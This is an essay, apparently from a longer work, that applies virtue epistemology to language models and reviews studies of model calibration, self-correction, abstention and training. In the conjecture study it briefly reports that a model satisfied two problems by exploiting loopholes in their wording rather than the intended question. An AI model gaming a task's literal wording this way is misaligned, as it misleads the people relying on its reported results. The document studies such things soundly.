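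Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google take this approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They discuss AI systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shape the information people rely on, for example by running experiments or reporting news. They set aside the question of whether such systems have justified beliefs. In their view, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. They also hold that a system that reliably behaves as an intellectually virtuous person would can serve the same purpose as that person, whatever its internal states.

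This tells us what a model would need but leaves open whether any model has it. Sosa's definition of a competence, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the requirement more precise: a competence is a disposition that has its basis in the agent and makes success highly likely in suitably normal conditions. This definition gives three conditions for calibration and self-correction.

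**Reliability.** A model's confidence has to show discrimination as well as calibration. A self-correcting model has to fix more answers than it spoils, which gets harder as the model gets better. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and then reviews all its answers, fixing a share $f$ of the wrong ones and spoiling a share $b$ of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)f-ab$$

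which is positive only if $f/b>a/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, the rate of fixing only has to exceed the rate of spoiling. At 90%, it has to be more than nine times as high. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, fixes five of its ten errors and spoils six good answers ends up with 89.

**Stability.** The ability should survive a change of subject or wording, but it's hard to say how wide a range to require. Philosophers face the same difficulty when deciding whether a person's relevant trait is open-mindedness in general or only open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood. Experiments have found that mood, and whether other people agree unanimously, can substantially influence what a person believes. The philosopher Mark Alfano used such findings to argue that most people's intellectual dispositions are too sensitive to trivial circumstances to be virtues. Few humans would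 pass a test of perfect stability, so it would be unfair to set one for models. A more reasonable rule would let a defender claim a narrow field, such as short factual questions in English, provided they name it before seeing the results. Within that field, rewording a question without changing its meaning should make little difference.

**Success through ability.** Zagzebski describes a woman, Mary, who sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is in the room too, out of her sight, so Mary's belief is true by luck. A model that reports 80% confidence on every question can also be calibrated by luck, if it happens to get 80% right. On a harder test where it gets 40% right, its confidence will be forty points too high. Researchers can test for this by making questions harder, or by removing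 a document that the answer depends on, and checking whether the model's confidence falls with its accuracy.

Some kinds of luck are compatible with ability. Sosa's archer still deserves credit for her bullseye if a gust of wind nearly spoiled the shot. Likewise, a model's good judgement on ordinary questions can be real even if some bizarre prompt would have disrupted it.

| Condition | What calibration requires | What self-correction requires |
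|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A small gap between confidence and accuracy, and higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | More wrong answers fixed than right answers spoiled |
| Stability | Similar results on new subjects within the claimed field and after rewording | Similar results on new subjects and with different requests for a review |
| Success through ability | Confidence that falls when questions get harder or evidence is missing | Finding errors without hints, or revising because of evidence rather than the mere fact of an objection |

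The last cell covers two abilities. A model might be poor at finding its own errors but good at judging evidence that someone else presents. A reliabilist could credit it with only the second ability.

### Virtues as a design goal

If a virtue is a trait with testable conditions, developers can try to build it. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to have three virtues: truthfulness, which means avoiding false assertions; intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being honest about them; and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs rather than be dogmatic. They also think a system should set out its evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that others can try to prove it wrong.

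Some companies now publish similar aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the character and behaviour it wants from its general-purpose Claude models. One aim is for Claude to be "calibrated", meaning that its uncertainty should fit the evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts it in tension with an official scientific or government position. Claude should also acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These demands are separate, because a model could judge accurately how likely it is to be right and then hide its doubts behind confident wording, the failure that *The Polite Liar* described. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest, so Claude can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

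Anthropic accepts that training may give a model false beliefs or flawed values without the model being aware of them. It wants people to keep enough oversight to find and correct these, and Claude to support that oversight. This is sensible, but it means Anthropic is relying on externally guided correction for errors the model cannot detect.

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules. It reports that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model trained on that rule might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person's needs. Something similar could happen with uncertainty. A developer who rewarded a caveat on every answer might get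 a model that attaches the same caveat to the boiling point of water and to a guess about an obscure battle, so users couldn't tell from the caveat which answer to check.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the headings of an earlier version, which include "Express uncertainty", "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic", along with an instruction to avoid errors of fact and reasoning.

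OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow the aims it published in the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that cover the text-only parts of the Spec. A grading model scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, complied 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking did best, at 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%.

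These figures modestly support the design version, because they suggest that developers can move a model's behaviour towards a written description. Guo and Wolfe report gains in honesty and transparency in particular. But they also point out that the later models had the advantage of training after more of the current text existed, and that the prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trip the model up. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also ranked first. Human reviewers had checked the scoring guides, but I would still want another company's model to repeat the grading. Most importantly, a score for following the whole Model Spec is weak evidence of calibration. A grader can see that a response expresses doubt, but testing whether the model doubts the right things requires comparing its responses with the correct answers over many questions.

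Marchal and colleagues describe the ability of leading models to show honesty and truthfulness as "somewhat limited and brittle". Models often misjudge the limits of their factual knowledge and tend to be overconfident. They are also not yet truth-seeking, since they do not independently question their representations, look for evidence against them or revise core beliefs in response. A model may use a search engine to confirm that a citation exists, for instance, but it does so because its training rewarded factual answers. The researchers suggest measures such as rewarding models for describing their uncertainty accurately and penalising a system that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another system.

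The design version is therefore mostly a claim about what is possible, but its results are easier to measure than those of ordinary moral education. A developer can ask a model the same ten thousand questions before and after a change in training and see whether its confidence has become more accurate. A teacher who wants a pupil to be humble can set an example and correct her, but has no comparable test of whether this worked.

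### Virtues that appear under questioning

Some people claim that a language model that bluffs when asked a question once may become more careful and more willing to admit mistakes when a person keeps asking for its reasons, offers reasons of their own, and points out contradictions. The evidence comes mainly from long conversations, including a case study of eight models. But the claim could mean several things, and the same transcript can fit all of them.

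Questioning could *reveal* a disposition the model already had, as an oral exam reveals what a candidate already knows. Or the exchange could *create* a disposition that lasts as long as the conversation, by changing the context but not the weights. Or the virtue could be *shared*, belonging to the person and the model together but to neither alone.

The idea of a shared virtue has precedents in philosophy. Alfano and Gus Skorburg argue that two people can partly constitute each other's intellectual character, and that tools and surroundings can become part of a thinker's dispositions when she is well integrated with them. John Greco treats the knowledge that passes from a speaker to a hearer as a joint achievement, like that of a research team doing work too complicated for any one member. Greco's account requires intentional cooperation, which a sceptic will say a model cannot offer. The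 argument about tools doesn't require it, but it is awkward for anyone defending the model, because if the model is like a good notebook, the virtue may be the person's, with the model as one of its parts.

Suppose a historian questions a model about the Hundred Years' War for an hour, and by the end its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better than it did at the start. If her questions revealed a disposition the model already had, signs of it should appear in a new conversation, perhaps when someone asks for the model's confidence in a different way. If her questions created the disposition, the improvement should carry over to new questions after she stops pressing, but disappear in a new conversation. If the virtue is shared between her and the model, the improvement should fade when she stops pressing or someone else takes over.

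The difference between revealing a disposition and creating one is partly a matter of degree. Because the weights are fixed, a conversation can only produce behaviour that they already allow. Even a created disposition therefore depends on a standing disposition to respond well to questioning, similar to that of a teachable pupil. A reliabilist could call this standing disposition a virtue provided someone is asking good questions, just as sight is a virtue provided there is enough light. Zagzebski requires a virtue to be deep and enduring, so she could not call it one, or at least could not count better judgement that lasts only an hour.

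A more serious difficulty is that the historian knows the subject. If she objects only when the model is wrong, her objections reveal which answers are wrong. To rule this out, she would have to challenge right and wrong answers alike, or someone who doesn't know the answers would have to question the model.

Defenders can reply that people need outside help too. As Marchal and colleagues point out, human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. We still call a scientist careful when her colleagues help keep her so. I think this is right about what virtue requires, but if the virtue needs a good questioner, it doesn't help a person who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the first reply.

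### Does a virtue need a love of truth?

For a responsibilist, all of this leaves out motive. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and the one based on Zagzebski's work includes motive. Under that definition, a model knows a claim if the claim is true, the model believes it, and the model's cause for believing it is "motivated only by truthfulness". A model believes a claim, in this sense, if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives.

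Zagzebski's example shows why she wants success to come from the virtuous act. A judge who cares about justice follows an impeccable procedure and finds the accused man guilty. The evidence is fake and the man is innocent, but someone has secretly swapped him with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge acted virtuously and the outcome was correct, but the virtue did not bring it about.

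The virtue-based definition was popular when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists gave the virtue-based definition a 4 or 5. The traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief received the same ratings from 47% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. The survey also asked whether language models know anything.

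| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and "now" meant 2024 at the latest. It also asked about knowledge rather than virtue. Still, most of the philosophers liked a definition of knowledge that mentions virtue, and only a third of them ruled out knowledge in language models in principle. Many of them evidently don't think the definition excludes machines, or haven't made up their minds.

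One answer to the demand for a motive is that Fierro and colleagues make it too strict with the word "only". A chemist who wants to understand a reaction may also want a promotion, and it would be absurd to conclude that she doesn't know her own results. Zagzebski asks for a characteristic motivation to reach the truth, which can exist alongside other motives.

Another reply is to look for the motive in behaviour. Marchal and colleagues regard a model's pursuit of accuracy as largely instrumental, a way of earning reward. But many pupils start out studying for marks, and we learn whether a pupil has come to care about the subject when she could get the marks without understanding it, for example by copying an answer unnoticed. Researchers could likewise observe a model in cases where a false answer would please the user or where nobody will check a citation. A model that stayed accurate across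 a wide range of such cases would show at least the outward pattern of a concern for truth. A responsibilist can insist that this pattern isn't the same as the motive, and a model that had merely learned to write as though it cared might pass the same tests. Anthropic also wants more than the pattern, since it says that by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom.

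Looking inside the model might help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to test whether a prediction is an act of intellectual virtue. They suggest tracing a claim to the training text that contains it, then using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to see whether the model distinguishes reliable texts from unreliable ones. They also suggest checking whether recalling a fact and guessing use different internal mechanisms. Either result would be good evidence that the model responds to the quality of its sources, but neither would show a motive, since a gambler who cares only about winning also needs to tell good tips from bad ones. Fierro and colleagues observe that, once we require concrete tests, knowledge from virtue may coincide with knowledge from justification.

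Responsibilists also argue that reliability is not enough to explain the value of knowledge. Zagzebski says a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. That seems right for someone who has already tasted the coffee, but someone who has to choose a machine before tasting anything has good reason to care which one is reliable. A person reading a model's answer that she can't check is in the same position as the person choosing a machine.

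*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* offers a compromise that assigns reliabilist virtues to fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising a face, and responsibilist virtues to slow, controlled thinking, such as solving problems and monitoring one's other mental processes. A thinker with only the first kind would be limited to settings where those abilities work, and one with only the second would waste enormous effort sorting raw information, so a competent AI model would need both. According to the abstract, AI models lack this two-part structure. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may have something loosely like it, since they can check a first attempt before committing to it. On this account, much of responsibilist virtue is skill in monitoring and inquiry, which can be tested even if the motive cannot.

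### Who deserves the credit?

Many virtue epistemologists hold that a person who knows something deserves credit for reaching the truth. A critic could accept that a model's confidence is accurate but say that the credit belongs to the engineers who trained it or the user who asked the right questions.

Jennifer Lackey uses two cases to object to the credit view. In the first, a visitor named Morris arrives at a Chicago railway station and asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. She gives him perfect directions, and he believes her. Lackey says that Morris now knows where the tower is, although his belief is true mainly because of the passer-by. The second case is innate knowledge. If people are born with some true belief, they have it mainly because of natural selection, so they seem to deserve no credit for it, but Lackey thinks they could still know it.

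Innate knowledge is the closer parallel to training. If Lackey is right about it, a lack of credit does not prevent knowledge, so the engineers' contribution is no reason to deny that a model knows something. If she is wrong because people deserve some credit for abilities that evolution gave them, it is hard to see why a model could deserve none for abilities that training gave it. A critic who says that deliberate design differs from evolution would need to explain why the designer's intentions should remove an ability from the thing designed.

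Wayne Riggs draws a distinction that makes this clearer. To give someone credit can mean to praise them, or it can mean to attribute the success to them. The engineers may deserve all the praise for a well-calibrated model. But when it puts low confidence on a wrong answer to a question they never thought of, they are not the ones sorting that answer from the good ones. Whatever does the sorting is in the model, as Sosa's definition of competence requires. (Riggs has in mind success attributable to an agent, so someone who denies that models are agents will not accept the last step.)

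The user's share of the credit is harder to separate. Sosa replies to Lackey that Morris deserves partial credit for what he learned, much as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass that shows the whole team's competence. Lackey answers that a standard for credit strict enough to exclude lucky successes will also exclude much of what people learn from one another, while one weak enough to include what Morris learned will also include lucky successes.

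An experiment could show more clearly than the definition has how much of a model's improvement under questioning is attributable to the model. Researchers could ask the same model the same questions, with follow-up questions from experts, beginners or a script that asks "What are your grounds?" after every answer. If the model's judgement improved about as much with the script as with the experts, most of the improvement would be attributable to the model. If it improved only with experts, a beginner would have no reason to expect the same results.

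## How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

In tests from 2025 and 2026, most language models were overconfident. Most also gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, so their confidence helps somewhat in telling them apart, even when it is far too high. The size of both effects depends heavily on the kind of task.

### Open research problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a recent model on mathematics problems that nobody was known to have solved, so the model couldn't simply remember the answers. The test also matches a practical need, because a mathematician who works with a model wants to know which problems are worth several hours of attempts.

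On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It was asked to choose half that were obscure and half that were fairly well known to specialists, and to include only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also gave each one a probability of success. Copies of the model then tried until 1 September to prove or refute all 100, with web search, computation and other copies working in parallel. A separate copy reviewed each claimed solution. The accepted solutions also have versions in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof step by step.

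Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had solutions before the model made its forecasts, although five of these were listed as open. Three did not state a clear true-or-false claim. On the last two, the model found a loophole in the wording, such as a parameter value that made the equation trivial, so it answered the question as written but not the one mathematicians care about. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes.

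| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% and above | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were too high in every band, and the expected calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate and said 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

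The model's confidence estimates ranked the problems quite well, with an AUROC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance level). The model solved four of the 17 problems where its confidence was at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do better to take those with the highest confidence estimates than to choose at random, which would yield about two solutions on average.

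The failures suggest why the model's confidence ratings were so high. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not establish. It reduced another, rated at 85%, to the signs of two explicit quantities and got no further. This mistake could inflate a forecast, since a route with five independent steps, each 80% likely to work, has only a 33% chance of working.

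Both findings call for caution. The model chose the problems itself, which would make even a fairly good forecaster look overconfident. If its estimates were noisy but right on average across all open problems, the problems it rated at 50% or more would include many it had overrated and few it had underrated. A mathematician who asks a model to suggest problems makes the same selection, so she faces the same overconfidence. But the experiment can't show that the model would be as far off on problems chosen by someone else, and it includes no forecasts below 50%.

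The ranking result depends on only nine successes. Two came from one argument and three from another, so about six were independent. Even if all nine were independent, the usual formula would give the AUROC a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. Eight of the nine were among the obscure problems. The model still ranked those problems fairly well (an AUROC of 0.730), but it had given the minimum 50% to the only better-known problem it solved. Khaitan and colleagues also did not control how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, its forecasts were accurate partly because of that extra effort. They tested only one model and had no human mathematicians make the same forecasts.

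### Questions with known answers

On ordinary test questions, the best models do much better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking three times per question for an answer and a probability. The questions fell into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

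Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. With only one person to compare against, the difference is not meaningful.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which hides a difference between the volunteer and Gemini. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, and Gemini got 82.7%. If each had stated that percentage as the confidence for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was about half of 0.208, while Gemini's was only 28% below 0.143. So the volunteer, though less accurate, seems to have had a better idea of which answers to doubt.

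Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the exact words. Within each generation, the larger model had the better score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, on the high setting. A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated, particularly if it is small.

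Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups. On the unknowable facts, good models reported 25% confidence but guessed right more often, perhaps because the answer options contained clues.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this mixture of over- and underconfidence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 older models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school entrance test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

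Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, people's accuracy falls faster than their confidence, so they are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the task. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within one, five, ten or twenty years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability. The models were overconfident about being within one year, giving an average probability of 34.2% when the actual figure was 9.6%, and underconfident about being within twenty years, giving 80.5% when the actual figure was 92.0%.

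The models that reason at length before answering did far better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Calibration is unusually easy on LifeEval because the questions include information about how hard they are, which legal and medical questions rarely do.

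Because of the hard-easy effect, any overall figure for overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. Michael and colleagues found nine points of overconfidence, but the same models could have been underconfident on a set with more trivia and fewer logic puzzles.

#### Recent models on a folder of documents

A more recent test shows how little a model's stated confidence can change with the difficulty of a question. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. A typical question required finding the version of a fund's rules in force on a certain date and then the clause that applied. Each model answered every question three times with a folder holding only the documents that contained the answer, and three times with a folder that also held many irrelevant ones. It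 gave its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy on the 97 answers it rated at 90% or above, averaging 94.5% when 94.8% were right. It was overconfident on the 20 answers it rated in the eighties, where its confidence averaged 86.2% and only 65% were right.

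Sánchez also gave the models a simpler test, reading values off charts. The table compares the three tasks. The average confidence in the last two rows is calculated from the figures he reports for each confidence group.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: stated | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
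| Relevant and irrelevant documents | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

The average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 hardly changed between the chart test and the documents. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed 98% on both, which closely matched its accuracy on the charts, but its accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points on the documents. Its good calibration on the charts was therefore largely luck, because its usual level of confidence happened to suit an easy test. Fable 5 stayed near 90%, which made it somewhat underconfident on the charts but was closer to the truth on the documents.

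Within a task, Fable 5 tended to give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. If all the answers in a confidence group count as tied, its AUROC is about 0.72 with only the relevant documents and 0.70 with the full folder. The same calculation gives GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.57 with the full folder, because 118 of its 123 answers were in the top group. Four of the other five, all with confidence below 90, were wrong.

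These gaps may be overstated. The automatic grader compared text, so it marked some correct answers wrong because they were written differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Sánchez checked a sample by hand and also found two defective questions. Across all six models with the full folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 under the original grading, compared with about 50% under a provisional regrading. With 41 questions and one researcher, the audit is too small to show which model is better calibrated. However, grading errors seem unlikely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer the same confidence.

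### Forecasts and multi-step tasks

The evidence on forecasting comes from earlier models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models' predictions on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on elections, sports results and other events. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the outcomes.

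Nel's headline result is that GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.395, by far the worst, although it did the most reasoning. That figure is probably an artefact of how the answers were scored. The instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It must usually have stated its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95%" meant 95% confidence in "no", but the scoring counted it as a 95% forecast of "yes". The answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show signs of the same mistake.

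A safer comparison ignores which way each forecast pointed and sets the model's average confidence in its favoured answer against its accuracy.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

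All five were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer an outlier, and its result gives little support to Nel's claim that reasoning makes calibration worse. Confidence seems to be a poor guide to which forecasts were right for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 71.0% confidence on the forecasts it got wrong, which implies about 75% on those it got right. Its Brier score was 0.227, barely better than the 0.24 it would have received for forecasting 40% on every question, which was the share that resolved as "yes". Some of this reflects the subject rather than the models, since nobody can know in advance which close matches will be upsets.

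A forecast about one's own work differs from other forecasts because the forecaster has some influence over the outcome. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked earlier models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict their success on programming tasks before attempting them. On 1,140 short tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Successive Claude models improved on both measures, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

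Barkan and colleagues then attached stakes to the forecasts by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. They picked the tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. Before each decision, the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out.

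Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost nothing. But Sonnet had barely improved at telling the feasible tasks from the others; it had lowered its confidence somewhat and become much more cautious. In general, the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates, so they lost money because the estimates were too high. This suggests that stated confidence is meaningful, since it predicted what the models did.

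In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix real software faults, using tools such as a file editor up to 70 times, and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. In the early steps, the Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would go on to complete, which improved their ranking of tasks by chance of success. Later their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and the ranking became worse than it had been at the start. The conjecture study suggests one possible reason, that models have trouble telling partial progress from success while they work. Models that reasoned at length were no better at estimating their chance of success than the others.

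### Knowing when not to answer

A model can act on its doubts without stating a number, by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company, which compares AI models, publishes two scores besides plain accuracy. If a model gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong out of $N$, gives $P$ partial answers and leaves $A$ unanswered, then

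$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{R-W}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{W+P+A}$$

An error lowers the net score by as much as a right answer raises it, and abstaining leaves it unchanged, so a model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The programming contracts have the same stakes. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that refused every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero, but its net score would also be zero.

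Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model in the latest results, with 68% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. The other values in each row below are calculated from these figures, with some rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
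|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. When they give a complete answer, Fable 5.1 is right about 76% of the time and Carbon about 93%. Carbon must be good at picking out the questions it can answer, because if it abstained at random, it could get about 93% of the whole test right, and no model comes near that.

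Whether Carbon is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring used earlier to illustrate abstention, where a wrong answer loses three points, Carbon would score about 45 per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 about two. If errors do no harm, as when a researcher collects leads to check later, Fable 5.1 is the better choice. Argon's extreme caution limits how many questions it gets right. It makes very few errors, yet its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

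In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested whether models abstain on questions they should usually be unable to answer. The 3,000 questions concern invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. They combined three measures into one score between 0 and 1: how often the model declined or hedged, how often it avoided making a false claim without hedging, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer.

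The 14 models in the main analysis scored between 0.31 and 0.81. Nearly all of them could find facts that were present in a document, so poor reading doesn't explain the spread. Models that held back more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. This fits the idea that declining to answer and estimating confidence are partly separate skills. A model could get full marks for restraint on this test by refusing every question. A test with many answerable questions, such as AA-Omniscience, would expose that.

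### Which reliabilist conditions current models meet

The reliabilist standard set out earlier requires calibration, discrimination, stability within a named field, and success that comes from ability rather than luck. Current models come closest to meeting it on discrimination. Most rank their answers or tasks better than chance, and the AUROC was around 0.7 both for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the conjectures and for Fable 5 on the documents. A ranking this accurate is useful for deciding what to check first, but when it compares a success with a failure, it gets the order wrong roughly three times in ten.

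The confidence figures that models state are well calibrated much less often. Fable 5's were well calibrated on one set of documents, at least for its most confident answers, and the best models on ConfidenceBench did fairly well. Both results are narrow. The evidence supports neither the claim that language models in general are calibrated nor the claim that none ever is.

Models most clearly fail the stability condition. Subtracting 16 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would be about right for the relevant documents, but would leave the model about 15 points underconfident on the charts. The same correction would leave the Ultra version's forecasts about conjectures roughly 35 points too high. Each kind of task would need its own correction, based on results from that kind of task, and a user with a new question may not know which one applies.

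The evidence on the last condition, success through ability, is mixed. These models' confidence responds to difficulty, but usually too weakly, as people's does. GPT-5.6 Sol reports 98% confidence about a chart, while its Ultra version reports about 62% for an open conjecture. The confidence of the reasoning models on LifeEval stayed close to the true odds when the question made the difficulty plain.

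A reliabilist can therefore credit some models with a narrow ability, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's ability to recognise which factual questions it can answer. The claim should extend to another field only after the model is tested in that field. The test should include hard questions, since almost any confident model looks calibrated on easy ones.

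## How training creates and damages calibration

The sceptics' dependence argument implies that a model's calibration depends wholly on its training. If so, calibration should appear at some stage of training and change when the training changes, and experiments have found both. Pretraining gives a model well-calibrated probabilities, and the usual kinds of post-training tend to make them less calibrated. Training with a different reward can then make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, at least on questions like those it trained on.

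### Why predicting text rewards honest probabilities

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to reduce its log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.11 if the probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

Suppose that a certain phrase leads to "Monday" in 70% of its appearances in the training text and to "Tuesday" in the rest. A model that gives "Monday" a probability of $q$ and "Tuesday" the remainder has an expected loss of

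$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The expected log loss is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.76 at $q=0.9$, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ equals the true frequency of 0.7. So log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and pretraining applies it to trillions of tokens.

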